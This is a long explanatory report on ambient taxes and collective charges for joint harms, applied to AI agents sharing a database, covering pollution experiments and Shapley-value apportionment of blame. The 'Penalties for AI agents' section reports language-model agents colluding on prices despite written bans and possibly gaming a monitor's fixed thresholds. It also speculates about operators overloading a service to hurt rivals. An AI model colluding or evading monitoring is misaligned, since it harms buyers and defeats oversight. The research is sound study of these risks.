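If the owner charged a rate of 5 on the whole load, with no target and no refund, each operator would pay 100 for a gain of 37.5. The obvious remedy is to charge only for the load above a target. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Pollution Control Policy* (Athanassoglou, 2009) shows that in a predictable world, a regulator can design the charge so that nobody pays or receives anything as long as everyone keeps to the plan. When pollution varies at random, payments become unavoidable. In the paper's model of competing firms, the average payment grows with the size of the random variation, but it is zero if the regulator aims to keep emissions constant.

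Karp argues that even a charge on the total need not be burdensome if the rate changes over time. Suppose the rate rises while the load is above the target and falls while it is below. An operator that sends more requests today raises the rate it will later pay on everybody's requests. This gives it an extra reason to hold back, so a lower rate is enough.

Karp's formulas imply that the database's operators would be better off if the owner could not meter their individual requests. Suppose that operators discount the future at 9% a year, and that each thousand requests above the target raises the rate by 0.02 a year. The rate then settles at about 0.56, and each operator pays 11. If the owner could meter individual requests and adjusted an individual rate in the same way, that rate would settle at 3.9 and each operator would pay 19.

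The result depends on operators being patient and the rate changing quickly. If the rate adjusts half as fast, each operator pays 56 under the charge on the total and 22 with individual meters. Karp's basic model also assumes that each firm treats the others' future behaviour as a fixed plan, which is a strong assumption for software agents that constantly respond to each other.

Even when the average bill is zero, actual bills vary. With the random traffic in the example, a rate of 5 makes each operator's bill vary by about 20 in either direction, which is more than half its gain from using the database. Segerson's derivation assumes polluters do not mind such risks. The USDA Economic Research Service thinks cautious producers would prefer rules about their inputs and methods, which they can control. Cooperating groups face less risk because a lower rate is enough for them. At a rate of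 1.25, bills in the example would vary by only about 5. Large AI companies could ignore these swings, but a small business that uses a few agents might not be able to.

The charge also affects who uses the database. Segerson observes that farmers can refuse the tax only by giving up farming. An AI operator can sometimes leave simply by switching to another data source, so charges at one site cannot go far above what access is worth.

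New arrivals cause the opposite problem. If a fifth operator joins and sends 5, the load rises to 25, and under the constant rate each of the five pays 25, including the four that changed nothing. The best load with five operators is about 22, so the owner has to revise the target as the number of users changes. The USDA Economic Research Service says that ambient charges also need lump-sum payments to bring in the right participants and keep out the wrong ones. On a site where new agents can appear within minutes, a target set once a year would soon be out of date, even if no one registered under several names to exploit a refund.

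### Using the charge as a threat

A regulator may not have to impose the tax. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, studied a policy that first gives polluters a chance to meet the target voluntarily. The regulator acts only if they fail, by paying for the information it needs and imposing a permanent ambient tax.

The threat of a tax can easily be too weak. Cutting requests from 10 to 5 costs an operator 12.5 a year. If a missed target triggers a tax from the following year on, but only on load above 20, an operator could ignore the target for a year, save 12.5, and then comply without ever paying the tax. The regulator can remove this incentive by lowering the threshold slightly. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a threshold of 19.75 is just low enough, because each operator would then pay 1.25 a year forever, which is worth 12.5 today.

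A lower threshold makes voluntary cuts possible but does not guarantee them. In the database example, no operator can bring the load down from 40 to 20 alone, so if each expects the others to do nothing, none will cut back. Segerson and Wu also show that when polluters differ, some can do less than their share because others will do more to avoid the tax. They prove that no threshold can both make efficient voluntary cuts an equilibrium and rule out this free-riding.

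A retroactive tax, which also covers the year in which the operators missed the target, removes both problems. The threshold can stay at 20, and the only equilibrium is for every operator to send 5 from the start. For the operators, this is the same as having the tax all along. The regulator saves the cost of gathering the information because it never has to carry out the threat.

Segerson and Wu also address the problem of limited wealth. They argue that a farmer who could not afford the full tax but can afford to cut pollution still has reason to comply, because missing the target would take everything the farmer owns. This argument fails for an operator with almost no assets, and running a few agents takes little capital.

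The threat also depends on the regulator being able to learn about individual polluters if it spends enough. *Tradable Permits Under Threat to Manage Nonpoint Source Pollution* (Ali, Le Grusse and Rio, 2008) considers cases where that is impossible or far too expensive. It combines tradable permits with the threat of a very high tax on every polluter if total pollution exceeds the target. Polluters that can cut back cheaply sell permits to those that cannot, and the regulator uses the market price to decide what tax rate to threaten next time. But since nobody can check whether a polluter keeps to its permits, the scheme still depends on how polluters respond to the collective threat.

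Governments would struggle to use the retroactive version because, as Segerson and Wu acknowledge, most taxes cannot apply to the past. A platform that controls access could avoid this problem by writing the charge into its terms from the start. It could measure the load over a month, charge nothing if the total stayed within the target, and otherwise bill every operator for that month.

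## Have collective charges changed behaviour when they were tested?

Economists have mostly tested ambient taxes in laboratories. They pay volunteers, usually students, to play polluters whose earnings depend partly on the group's total pollution, and check whether they cut back as the theory predicts. Groups often end up near the target, but individual members often don't make the choices the theory predicts, and some lose a lot of money because of other people's choices.

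### Accurate groups, inaccurate members

In an early experiment, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) tested group incentives for workers and concluded that preventing shirking takes either costly monitoring or competition between teams. Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, adapted their experiment to pollution and tested four collective schemes. Some followed Holmström's design, which has several equilibria, and others followed Segerson's, in which the right choice is the only equilibrium. Spraggon found that a scheme could bring a group's total to the target without any monitoring, even when chance affected the total. But no scheme got every individual to choose correctly, so someone who did the right thing could still owe a large fine.

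*Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon, 2007) used the same basic design. In each of 25 rounds, the six people in a group each chose a number between 0 and 100, and a higher number earned its chooser more. But everyone lost 0.3 points for every unit by which the group's total exceeded 150, and gained 0.3 points for every unit by which it fell short. This made each person's best choice 25, whatever the others did. Without the charge it would have been 100, for a group total of 600.

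When the members knew each other's payoffs, their total averaged 158, and they achieved 96% of the possible improvement over having no charge. Economists call this percentage efficiency. Splitting the database's bill equally among the four operators gives an efficiency of 64%.

Individual choices averaged 26, with a standard deviation of about 14. This spread caused almost all of the 4% loss in efficiency. When people knew neither the others' payoffs nor the size of the group, their choices still averaged 25, but the standard deviation rose to about 25 and efficiency fell to 89%. Spraggon had expected people with less information to concentrate on their own payoffs and choose better.

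Individual mistakes probably persist because the person who makes them loses so little. Someone who chose 45 instead of 25 lost only 0.8 points out of 13.75, while each of the other five lost 6 points.

Spraggon warns that a firm could exploit this by deliberately polluting too much in order to raise its competitors' bills. The database is vulnerable in the same way. At a constant rate of 5, an operator that sends 7 thousand requests an hour instead of 5 thousand loses only 2 but adds 10 to each rival's bill. A company that competes with the other three might think the loss worthwhile.

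The scheme worked less well when the polluters differed in size. Spraggon also ran groups with three large polluters, who could choose up to 125, and three small ones, who could choose up to 75. The best choices were 50 for the large polluters and 0 for the small ones. The table gives the results when everyone knew everyone's payoffs, with the equal groups for comparison.

| Type of participant | Best choice | Average choice | Average total earnings (Canadian dollars) |
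|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 25 | 26 | 13.27 |
| Large polluters | 50 | 35 | 7.29 |
| Small polluters | 0 | 22 | 13.91 |

The large polluters cut too much and the small ones too little. The total averaged 170, not far above the target, but efficiency fell to 85%. Large and small polluters would have earned the same if everyone had made the best choice, but the large ones earned about half as much. With the least information, efficiency was 80%, and four of the nine large polluters had gone bankrupt by the last round. Spraggon's earlier *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* likewise found that unequal groups could reach the target, but with substantial inefficiency and inequality.

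Spraggon (1999) attributes individual departures from the predicted choices to a preference for equity and to error. If all six members of an unequal group chose 25, they would meet the target exactly and might feel that they had shared the work equally. But the large polluters would earn 5 points a round and the small ones 20. In a separate analysis of individual decisions, Spraggon (2002) found that two thirds of participants behaved as if they were maximising their own earnings. Another 28% seemed to have other preferences, and 6% chose at random.

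A regulator that looked only at the total would probably call these results a success. But the outcome for the operators depends heavily on whether they are alike. On a shared AI service, a few companies may send most of the requests while thousands of others send very few, which is closer to Spraggon's unequal groups than to the equal ones.

### Fines and subsidies

Fines that start at a threshold have a weaker record than charges at a constant rate, as the theory suggests. *Collective versus Random Fining* (Alpízar, Requate and Schram, 2004) tested such fines on 37 pairs of students and 16 pairs of managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute rivers with the water used to wash the fruit.

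Each member of a pair chose how many units of pollution to cut, from none to three. The best outcome was for both to cut two. If the pair cut fewer than four units in total, it owed a fine of 34 points. The two members shared the fine in one scheme, while in the other, one member picked at random paid all of it.

Each pair played both schemes, for five rounds each. In any given round, between 13% and 38% of pairs reached the best outcome under the scheme they played first, and between 33% and 69% did under the scheme they played second. After allowing for the order of play, the researchers found no significant difference between shared and random fines. This agrees with the theory for people who do not mind risk. The experiment did not test Rasmusen's balanced lotteries, because the unlucky member's fine did not go to the other member.

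The experiment gave people little reason to comply, which may help explain these poor success rates. If one member cut two units and the other only one, the one who cut less earned 72 points instead of 74, while their partner's earnings fell from 74 to 32. Those 2 lost points were worth about 17 cents to a manager and less than 2 cents to a student. A larger fine might well have worked better.

Students mostly cut too little, while managers cut too much about as often as too little. Every manager who paid a random fine cut more in later rounds. Only about half of the fined students did, and many of them soon went back to cutting less. Some participants privately told the researchers they thought random fines were unfair.

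Experience with similar schemes does not always bring people closer to the efficient outcome. *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* compared both kinds of fine with an ambient tax that pays a subsidy when total pollution is below the target. Neither fine produced the efficient outcome, and experienced participants cut pollution even less. The tax with a subsidy did better, though participants tended to cut slightly too much, and more so with experience.

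Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, found much worse results for the subsidy. In their experiment, the pollution also harmed the polluters themselves. An ambient tax without a subsidy and a tax on the polluters' inputs were both very efficient and reliable, and a group fine was fairly efficient. The ambient tax with a subsidy had very unreliable effects and left people worse off than no regulation at all. In an earlier version of the paper, *Efficiency of Nonpoint Source Pollution Instruments with Externality Among Polluters* (2002), they attributed this failure to "an ambient tax", apparently meaning the version with the subsidy, so summaries of this research can seem to contradict each other.

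It is unclear why the subsidy failed here when it worked for Spraggon's equal groups. People who suffer from the pollution may already have an additional reason to cut back together, so adding a subsidy makes them cut back too much. AI operators may be in that position, since slow answers from an overloaded database also harm the operators whose agents overloaded it. The evidence therefore favours an ambient tax with no subsidy when pollution is below the target.

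A regulator may not need to know the right tax rate in advance. Vossler, Suter and Poe (2013) tested taxes whose rate adjusted automatically. They varied the starting rate, the speed of adjustment, and whether the tax applied to the total or to each firm's own emissions. Once behaviour settled, groups met the pollution standard on average in every case. Participants could cut pollution further to lower future rates, which is the incentive Karp's theory relies on. Under this approach, the database's owner would set a rate, watch the load, and correct the rate every month or so.

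### When polluters can talk

In theory, polluters who can agree on a plan will cut pollution far too much if the scheme pays subsidies. Spraggon's equal groups had a strong incentive to do this, because each member would have earned 50 points a round instead of 13.75 if all six had chosen zero. They could not talk to each other and did not manage it, and average totals were above the target in every condition. When people knew less about each other, zero was still the most common choice in the equal groups, so some members may have been trying to collude or playing safe.

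Experiments that allow cooperation broadly support the theory. Ali and colleagues discuss three experimental papers, including one by Poe and colleagues (2004) on polluters who can cooperate, and conclude that collective schemes reach the pollution goal, but that a tax with a subsidy can lead people to cut pollution too much.

An ambient tax without a subsidy appears safe from this problem. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2016) report in *Nonpoint source pollution* that Suter and colleagues (2008) found the tax very efficient whether or not participants could talk, which matches the calculation for the four operators. Sarr and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Suter, Vossler and Poe, which compared equal with unequal emitters, as demonstrating the tax's efficiency.

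Talking can also help a regulator, because a group that cooperates needs only a fraction of the usual tax rate, as Millock and Salanié showed. Sarr and colleagues tested such a tax on 192 students in Strasbourg, in groups of eight. In each of 24 rounds, each member chose a number from 0 to 20, and the group paid tax on its total above 64 at an eighth of the usual rate. At that rate, a selfish member would choose 19, but the group would earn most if everyone chose 8, which was also best for society.

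Some groups could not communicate. Others could exchange written messages for three minutes after every four rounds, free or for a fee. In two conditions, members voted on whether to hold a discussion, and if the vote passed, only those who had voted for it paid.

| Condition | Number of groups | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 4 | 110 |
| Free discussion | 8 | 85 |
| Compulsory discussion, fee of 200 points | 4 | 91 |
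| Discussion after a vote, fee of 10 points | 4 | 90 |
| Discussion after a vote, fee of 200 points | 4 | 109 |

A group of selfish members would have totalled 152, so even the groups that could not talk got almost halfway from there to the best total. Some of this apparent cooperation may have been error, because the selfish choice of 19 was only one below the maximum and most mistakes would therefore have lowered the total.

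Free discussion took groups about three quarters of the way, to an efficiency of at most 95%, compared with at most 77% without it. But totals fell just after each discussion and then gradually rose again. Nothing other than free discussion made a statistically significant difference, which is not surprising because most conditions had only four groups.

People were reluctant to pay to talk. At a fee of 10 points, 8 of 16 votes passed. At 200 points, only one did, although each member would gain more than that from a single round of full cooperation. Sarr and colleagues also cite Ostrom and colleagues (1992), who found that repeated communication stopped helping when more money was at stake.

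These results suggest that people who can talk for free move towards whatever earns the group the most. In Strasbourg, that happened to be the outcome the regulator wanted. With a full-rate tax and a subsidy, the outcome that earns the group the most would be an empty database.

### Collective charges outside the laboratory

Governments have been reluctant to try collective charges. In the late 1990s, the USDA Economic Research Service reviewed the economic incentives in American federal programmes and found none based on either the total pollution in a body of water or measured runoff from individual farms. No government seems to have levied a pure ambient tax since. Sarr and colleagues think such a tax would be politically difficult because every firm would pay the full cost of an increase in pollution caused by any one of them.

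The closest case is in Florida, where the Everglades Forever Act taxes farmland to reduce the phosphorus draining into the Everglades wetlands. The tax began in 1994 at $24.89 per acre a year. Under the original schedule, it was to rise every four years, to as much as $35 by 2006, unless phosphorus across the whole basin fell by 25%. Inspectors measure the phosphorus in water that collects in drainage ditches, so all the farmers face the same rate per acre, which depends on their combined results.

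This resembles Segerson's fixed penalty more than a charge for each unit of pollution. At the highest rate, a farmer with 1,000 acres would pay about $10,000 a year more than at the starting rate. Cutting phosphorus saves the farmer that money only if it helps the basin reach 25%. A farm that releases no phosphorus pays the same per acre as its most polluting neighbour.

The USDA Economic Research Service nevertheless expected the tax to encourage better farming practices and pressure from farmers on uncooperative neighbours. It expected little free-riding because there were few farmers. It also thought that taxing each farm's phosphorus directly would be more efficient and, with so few farmers, perhaps practical. Even a large fall in phosphorus would not show how much the collective part of the tax had achieved, because there is no identical basin without a collective charge for comparison.

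Pressure between neighbours may be harder to reproduce among AI operators. Farmers in one basin can often see what happens on the next farm and will meet its owner again, whereas operators using the same public database may not know who the others are.

Collective rewards had some success in an experiment by Rodriguez, Pfaff and Velez (2020) with 640 people from mining communities in a polluted area of Colombia's Pacific coast. Individual miners there are hard to monitor, but anyone can measure forest cover or water quality. Participants received a reward if their group met a target, and the researchers varied how strict the target was and whether it became stricter or looser over time. Groups could reach efficient compliance, and some did more than was efficient. The participants were playing a game, so the experiment did not test a charge on actual mining.

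### Penalties for AI agents

Researchers have also begun to test penalties on software. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put language model agents in charge of two firms competing in a Cournot market, where the firms chose how much of two products to make each round and prices fell as total output rose. In such markets, agents often divide the products between them so that each firm faces little competition.

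The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some markets had two copies of the same model and others had two different models, which made six combinations. Each combination ran 15 times under each of three sets of rules, for 90 runs per set. The first set did not prohibit collusion. The second added a written ban to the agents' instructions, with no penalties. Under the third, a program monitored the firms' output and prices, issued warnings, and then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit. It could also suspend a firm from the market.

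| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Warnings and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The fines reduced collusion in all six combinations, but the threat of a fine did not always prevent it. The program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, and issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

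It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the agents also received a notice every round describing what the program was monitoring, what penalties they faced and how to return to good standing. Firms could also earn credits for better behaviour. The program looked for the same signs that the researchers used to measure collusion, namely how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, so an agent could have learned to avoid those signs while still keeping prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds.

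This scheme differed considerably from an ambient tax, because the program saw each firm's output and fined firms individually, according to their own profits rather than the harm to buyers. Some warning signs, such as a concentrated market, depended on both firms, so a firm's risk of a fine could still depend on what its rival did. The experiment shows that language model agents can respond to money when they ignore instructions, but not how they respond when their bill depends only on a total. Any charge on operators would rely on agents responding to money.

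Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, appear to reach a much less favourable conclusion about charging for harm. They simulated agents whose trades with each other could harm others. Each of the two agents in a trade had to pay for a set share of its expected harm. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, total welfare fell from 262 to −67.5, while the average probability that an accepted trade was harmful stayed at 0.315. Raising a tax on all transactions from 0% to 30% also cut welfare, from 136 to 72, and trades became slightly more harmful.

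Aiersilan and Savitt explain that the agents followed fixed scripts and could not change their behaviour in response to a charge, so these figures do not show that charges fail to deter. The welfare measure also appears to include what the agents paid but not the benefit to anyone who received the money. Because both agents in a trade paid, at 100% the pair paid for the harm twice, which resembles the database's full-damage charge without the refund.

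A companion simulation did let agents adjust which trades they accepted. With the charge at 100%, their adjustments reduced the measured harm by 34% and recovered much of the lost welfare. Aiersilan and Savitt also ran small tests with language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Claude and GPT-4o Mini, to check whether their measurements worked on such agents and to see how the agents behaved. They did not test whether a charge on harm deterred these agents. Every charge in the simulations depended on an agent's own trades, so none was an ambient tax.

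Other researchers have used AI to design taxes. Aiersilan and Savitt mention the AI Economist (Zheng and colleagues, 2022), which used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to find tax policies for simulated economies. They also mention later projects that simulate taxation with language models. Such methods could help a regulator search for a good rate, but they address general tax policy rather than a harm whose sources nobody can separate.

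There does not yet seem to be a test of an ambient tax on AI agents that belong to independent operators.

### Would AI agents respond as people did?

Experiments with people are only a partial guide to how AI agents would respond. Much of the inefficiency in Spraggon's experiments came from people choosing numbers that were too high or too low. Under a constant rate, the right choice can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. An agent given its operator's gains and the rate should rarely get this wrong, and it has no obvious reason to choose equal numbers for fairness. Ambient taxes might therefore deter agents more precisely than they deterred students.

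Collusion, however, is likely to be worse among AI agents than among the students. The pricing agents kept prices high without talking, but students who could not talk did not find the profitable plan of all choosing zero. Agents can also exchange messages for almost nothing, without the fee that discouraged most discussions in Strasbourg. Easier coordination could help a low-rate scheme that depends on cooperation, but it makes subsidies more dangerous than the laboratory results suggest.

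In these experiments, the person who paid the charge also made the choice, whereas with AI agents the operator pays and the agent chooses. *Institutional AI* reminded its agents of the penalties every round, but an operator might never mention the charge to its agent, or might notice it only when the monthly bill arrives.

The pollution experiments also do not show whether operators would still respond when their own effect on the bill is tiny compared with everyone else's. The experiments that reported group sizes used groups of two, six or eight members, whereas a popular online service may have thousands of operators.

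Managers and students reacted differently to the same fine, and language models reacted differently to the same ban, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor. But tests on software are easy to repeat. Researchers could run the database example with agents from several developers, tell each agent to serve only its own operator's interests, and charge every operator based on the total load. They could then add a subsidy, let the agents exchange messages, or leave the charge out of some agents' instructions, and see which change weakens the charge's effect the most.

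## How can a share of a joint harm be calculated for each agent?

A charge on the total load makes each operator's bill depend on what the others do. If the database's owner can meter individual requests, it could instead assign each operator a share of the damage. The owner can't calculate that share from the meter readings alone, because the same requests add more to the damage the later they arrive. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for calculating each agent's share. Most start from the harm that each possible group of agents would have done without the rest.

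### What each group would have done without the others

A harm function v assigns each subset S of the agents a number v(S), the harm that would have occurred if only the agents in S had acted. Four operators form 16 subsets, counting the empty one, which does no harm. The value v(N) is the harm that all four actually caused together, and the other values are hypothetical, as Ferey and Dehez (2016) explain in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, which applies harm functions to lawsuits with several wrongdoers.

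For the database, the damage formula gives every value. If each operator sends 10 thousand requests an hour, the damage is 12.5 for any one operator alone, 50 for any two, 112.5 for any three and 200 for all four.

Most harms have no formula for calculating each agent's share. An investigator can sometimes replay the incident by running the same software from the same starting point without some of the agents. Replays are easier with programs than with people, but a language model may act differently the second time, and the remaining agents may react to an agent's absence. If one of two pricing agents had charged the competitive price, its rival would probably have cut its price too, and the investigator has to decide whether to include the effect of that cut in the first agent's share. Where a replay is impossible, the investigator can only simulate the harm with a model of how it arises.

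The investigator also has to decide what a missing agent would have done instead. In *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) studied robots and pedestrians that get in each other's way, and compared each one's movement with standing still. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compared a team's results with what its members could have achieved by acting as well as possible. For now, suppose a missing operator would have sent no requests.

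### Averaging over every order of arrival

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out contribution, which is the actual harm minus the harm that would have occurred without one agent, or v(N) − v(N without i). In the database case, charging each operator this amount treats each one as the last to arrive, so the total charged far exceeds the damage. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the measure is a numerical version of the but-for test. Ferey and Dehez show that an agent is a but-for cause exactly when its leave-one-out contribution equals the whole harm.

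The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 that always divides the total exactly. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, and that each one takes responsibility for the increase in harm when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average increase over every possible order. With n agents, the formula is

Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

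where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out agent i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the agents in S come before agent i. Each database operator adds 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5, depending on whether it comes first, second, third or fourth. These positions are equally likely, so its Shapley value is 50, and the four values add up to 200.

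The same method works when operators send different amounts. Suppose one operator sends x out of a total load of X. If the load is L when the operator joins, the damage rises from L²/8 to (L + x)²/8, an increase of xL/4 + x²/8. Each other operator comes before this one in half the orders, so L averages (X − x)/2. The operator's share is therefore x(X − x)/8 + x²/8, which simplifies to xX/8. Operators sending 20, 10, 5 and 5 requests would owe 100, 50, 25 and 25, in proportion to the requests they sent.

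An operator's share of the cost is not always proportional to the number of requests it sends. In the version of the example where the database crashes once the load passes 25, and a crash costs 100, the same four operators would owe about 58, 25, 8 and 8. The largest operator sends half the requests but owes more than half the cost, because the other three operators could not crash the database without it.

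Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties:

- **Budget balance.** The shares add up to the harm. Game theorists call this property efficiency.
- **Symmetry.** Two agents that add the same harm to every group pay the same.
- **Null agent.** An agent that adds nothing to any group pays nothing.
- **Additivity.** If a case combines two separate harms, an agent's share of the combined harm is the sum of its shares of each.

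Ferey and Dehez regard the first three as obvious requirements for a court, since the victim should recover exactly the loss and a party that caused nothing should pay nothing. They defend additivity with the example of three polluters who destroy two fish farms on one lake. Each polluter should owe the same total whether a court hears the two claims together or separately. For the database, additivity means that an operator's monthly bill equals the sum of its hourly bills.

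The economist Peyton Young later showed that a single condition can replace additivity and the null-agent rule. An agent's share must depend only on what the agent adds to each group, and must never fall when those additions rise. The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies this condition along with budget balance and symmetry.

### Two measures that do not divide the total

The Banzhaf index also averages the harm an agent adds to each group of other agents, but gives every group the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The result is the agent's average effect if a separate coin toss decides whether each of the others takes part. For the database it happens to equal the Shapley value. In general, the agents' shares don't add up to the total harm, and Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that they can exceed it.

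*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) instead uses formal models of cause and effect. It defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1, because one changed vote would have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's degree is 1/6.

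The table below compares the measures on three cases. In the first, a loss of 100 occurs if at least three of five agents act, and all five do. In the second, a loss of 100 requires both A and B, and C makes no difference. The third is the database case, with four operators sending 10 each.

| Measure | Any three of five suffice (harm 100) | A and B both needed, C irrelevant (harm 100) | Database (harm 200) |
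|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out contribution | 0 each | 100, 100, 0 | 87.5 each |
| Shapley value | 20 each | 50, 50, 0 | 50 each |
| Banzhaf index | 37.5 each | 50, 50, 0 | 50 each |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 each | 1, 1, 0 | does not apply |

The first case is overdetermined, so each agent's leave-one-out contribution is zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever agent joins third triggers the loss, and each agent is third in a fifth of the orders. For the Banzhaf index, an agent triggers the loss when exactly two of the other four are present, which happens for 6 of the 16 possible groups. The degree of responsibility is 1/3 because two others would have to drop out before any given agent became essential.

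Leave-one-out contributions add up to zero in the first case and twice the loss in the second, so they can understate or overstate the total harm. The degree of responsibility is not a share, and Halpern (2014) notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that it does not behave like a probability either. A regulator could scale the degrees to add up to the harm, which would give the same answers as the Shapley value in the first two cases, but not in every case.

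Ferey and Dehez describe a pond where 75 units of a chemical are enough to kill the salmon. One firm pours in 50 units and two others pour in 30 each. The salmon would have survived without the first firm, so under the but-for test that firm pays for all the damage, even though it could not have killed them alone. Under the Shapley value, the first firm pays two thirds and the others pay one sixth each. Under scaled degrees of responsibility, the first firm would pay half and the others a quarter each.

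The Shapley value ignores some differences that people might care about. Ferey and Dehez also describe a bridge that collapses because three people have each left a weight on it. The heaviest weight alone would have caused the collapse, and so would the two lighter ones together. The formula again gives two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. It therefore treats a person who could have caused the collapse alone, but whose weight wasn't needed, the same as the firm that could have caused no harm alone but was essential to it.

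A harm function also omits whose action took effect first. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Either throw alone would have shattered the bottle, so the Shapley value splits the loss equally. A causal model that records which rock hit the bottle gives Billy a degree of responsibility of 0. Suzy's is 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical situations the modeller allows. Similar questions would arise if one AI agent deleted a file a second before another was due to delete it.

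### Calculating shares for a thousand agents

Leave-one-out contributions for n agents require n + 1 values of the harm function, while an exact Shapley calculation generally requires all 2ⁿ. That is 16 values for four operators, about a million for twenty, and a 362-digit number for 1,200 agents.

The simplest way to reduce the number of values needed is to treat each operator as one party, since the operator pays for all its agents anyway. If four operators ran 300 agents each, 16 values would again be enough.

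Sampling makes larger cases manageable. An investigator can draw random orders, add the parties one by one in each order, record how much harm each one adds, and average the results for each party. If a database operator's true share is 50, a single random order would give 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 or 87.5. The average of 100 orders would typically be within about 3 of the true share, and the average of 10,000 within about 0.3.

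Estimating each agent's share takes many more samples when the harm has a threshold. Suppose that an outage occurs if any 600 of 1,200 separately owned agents act. Each agent triggers the outage in only one order out of 1,200, so estimating its share to within about 10% takes some 120,000 random orders. Finding the agent that triggers the outage in each order takes about ten replays by repeatedly halving the range, for a total of more than a million replays. This would be practical for a quick simulation but not for replays in which hundreds of language models run for an hour. If the agents are known to be interchangeable, sampling is unnecessary because their shares are equal by symmetry.

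The degree of responsibility is no easier to calculate. Chockler and Halpern proved that doing so for general causal models is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast method that always works.

### Banks' shares of a financial crisis

Bank regulators face a version of this problem, because several banks failing together can do far more damage than the same banks failing one at a time. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *The systemic importance of financial institutions*, used the Shapley value to divide the risk of a crisis among banks. They wrote it for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks.

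They illustrate the method with three parties that each produce 4 units alone. A and B produce 9 together, A and C produce 10, B and C produce 11, and all three produce 15. B's share is 5, the average of what B produces alone (4), what it adds on average when it joins one other party (6) and what it adds when it joins both (5). The same calculation gives A a share of 4.5 and C a share of 5.5.

For banks, the quantity to divide is the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases, which Tarashev and colleagues estimated with a simulation. In the simulation, a bank fails when its assets lose too much value. That value depends partly on a factor that affects every bank and partly on chance events specific to that bank. The method requires a measure of risk for every possible group of banks. The researchers suggest sorting banks into a few broad categories to reduce the work and avoid relying on overly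 precise estimates.

A bank's share of the risk grew faster than its size. In a system of ten banks that differed only in size, the largest was about five times as big as the smallest but had nearly ten times its share. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio later proved in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (2016) that this holds generally in their model when everything else is equal. It happens because large banks play a disproportionate part in the worst cases, much as the largest operator did when the database crashed.

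Size was not a reliable guide among real banks, however. Tarashev and colleagues applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using market data from the end of 2007. The largest institution had the largest share, but one of the smallest had the fourth largest because it was relatively likely to fail, even though it was also among the least exposed to the common factor.

Garratt, Webber and Willison's *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* applies a generalisation of the Shapley value to crises that begin when the system's total losses pass a critical threshold. Such a crisis resembles an outage that occurs once too many agents act.

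These methods divide a risk instead of a harm that has already happened. A platform could similarly charge operators for the risk of an outage before one occurs. It would need a credible simulation of how the agents behave together, but no one has studied AI agents for nearly as long as regulators have studied banks.

### Harms that build up in sequence

Some joint harms develop in steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, applied the Shapley value to lawsuits of this kind. If three wrongdoers in turn add d₁, d₂ and d₃ to a victim's loss, their shares are:

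- first: d₁ + d₂/2 + d₃/3
- second: d₂/2 + d₃/3
- third: d₃/3

The harm added at each step can be divided equally among the agents whose acts were necessary for that step, so no agent bears a share of harm that came before its own act. Suppose that one AI agent publishes a false price, which does damage of 10. A second agent copies it into a market report, adding 20, and a third trades on the report, adding 30. Their shares are 30, 20 and 10. The first agent bears the largest share, although it directly did the least damage.

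A court may think the trading agent was more careless and should pay more. Ferey and Dehez allow for this with a weighted version of the Shapley value, in which the parties to each step divide it according to their degree of fault. They argue that this matches the method in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. That method first divides the damage into parts according to who caused them, then divides each part according to responsibility.

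They also apply it to an English case, *Webb v Barclays Bank*. An employee fell in the bank's forecourt because of the bank's negligence, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second, which comes to £81,947. The hospital trust was responsible for the other £84,006. Under an unweighted Shapley value, the bank would have owed £109,949.

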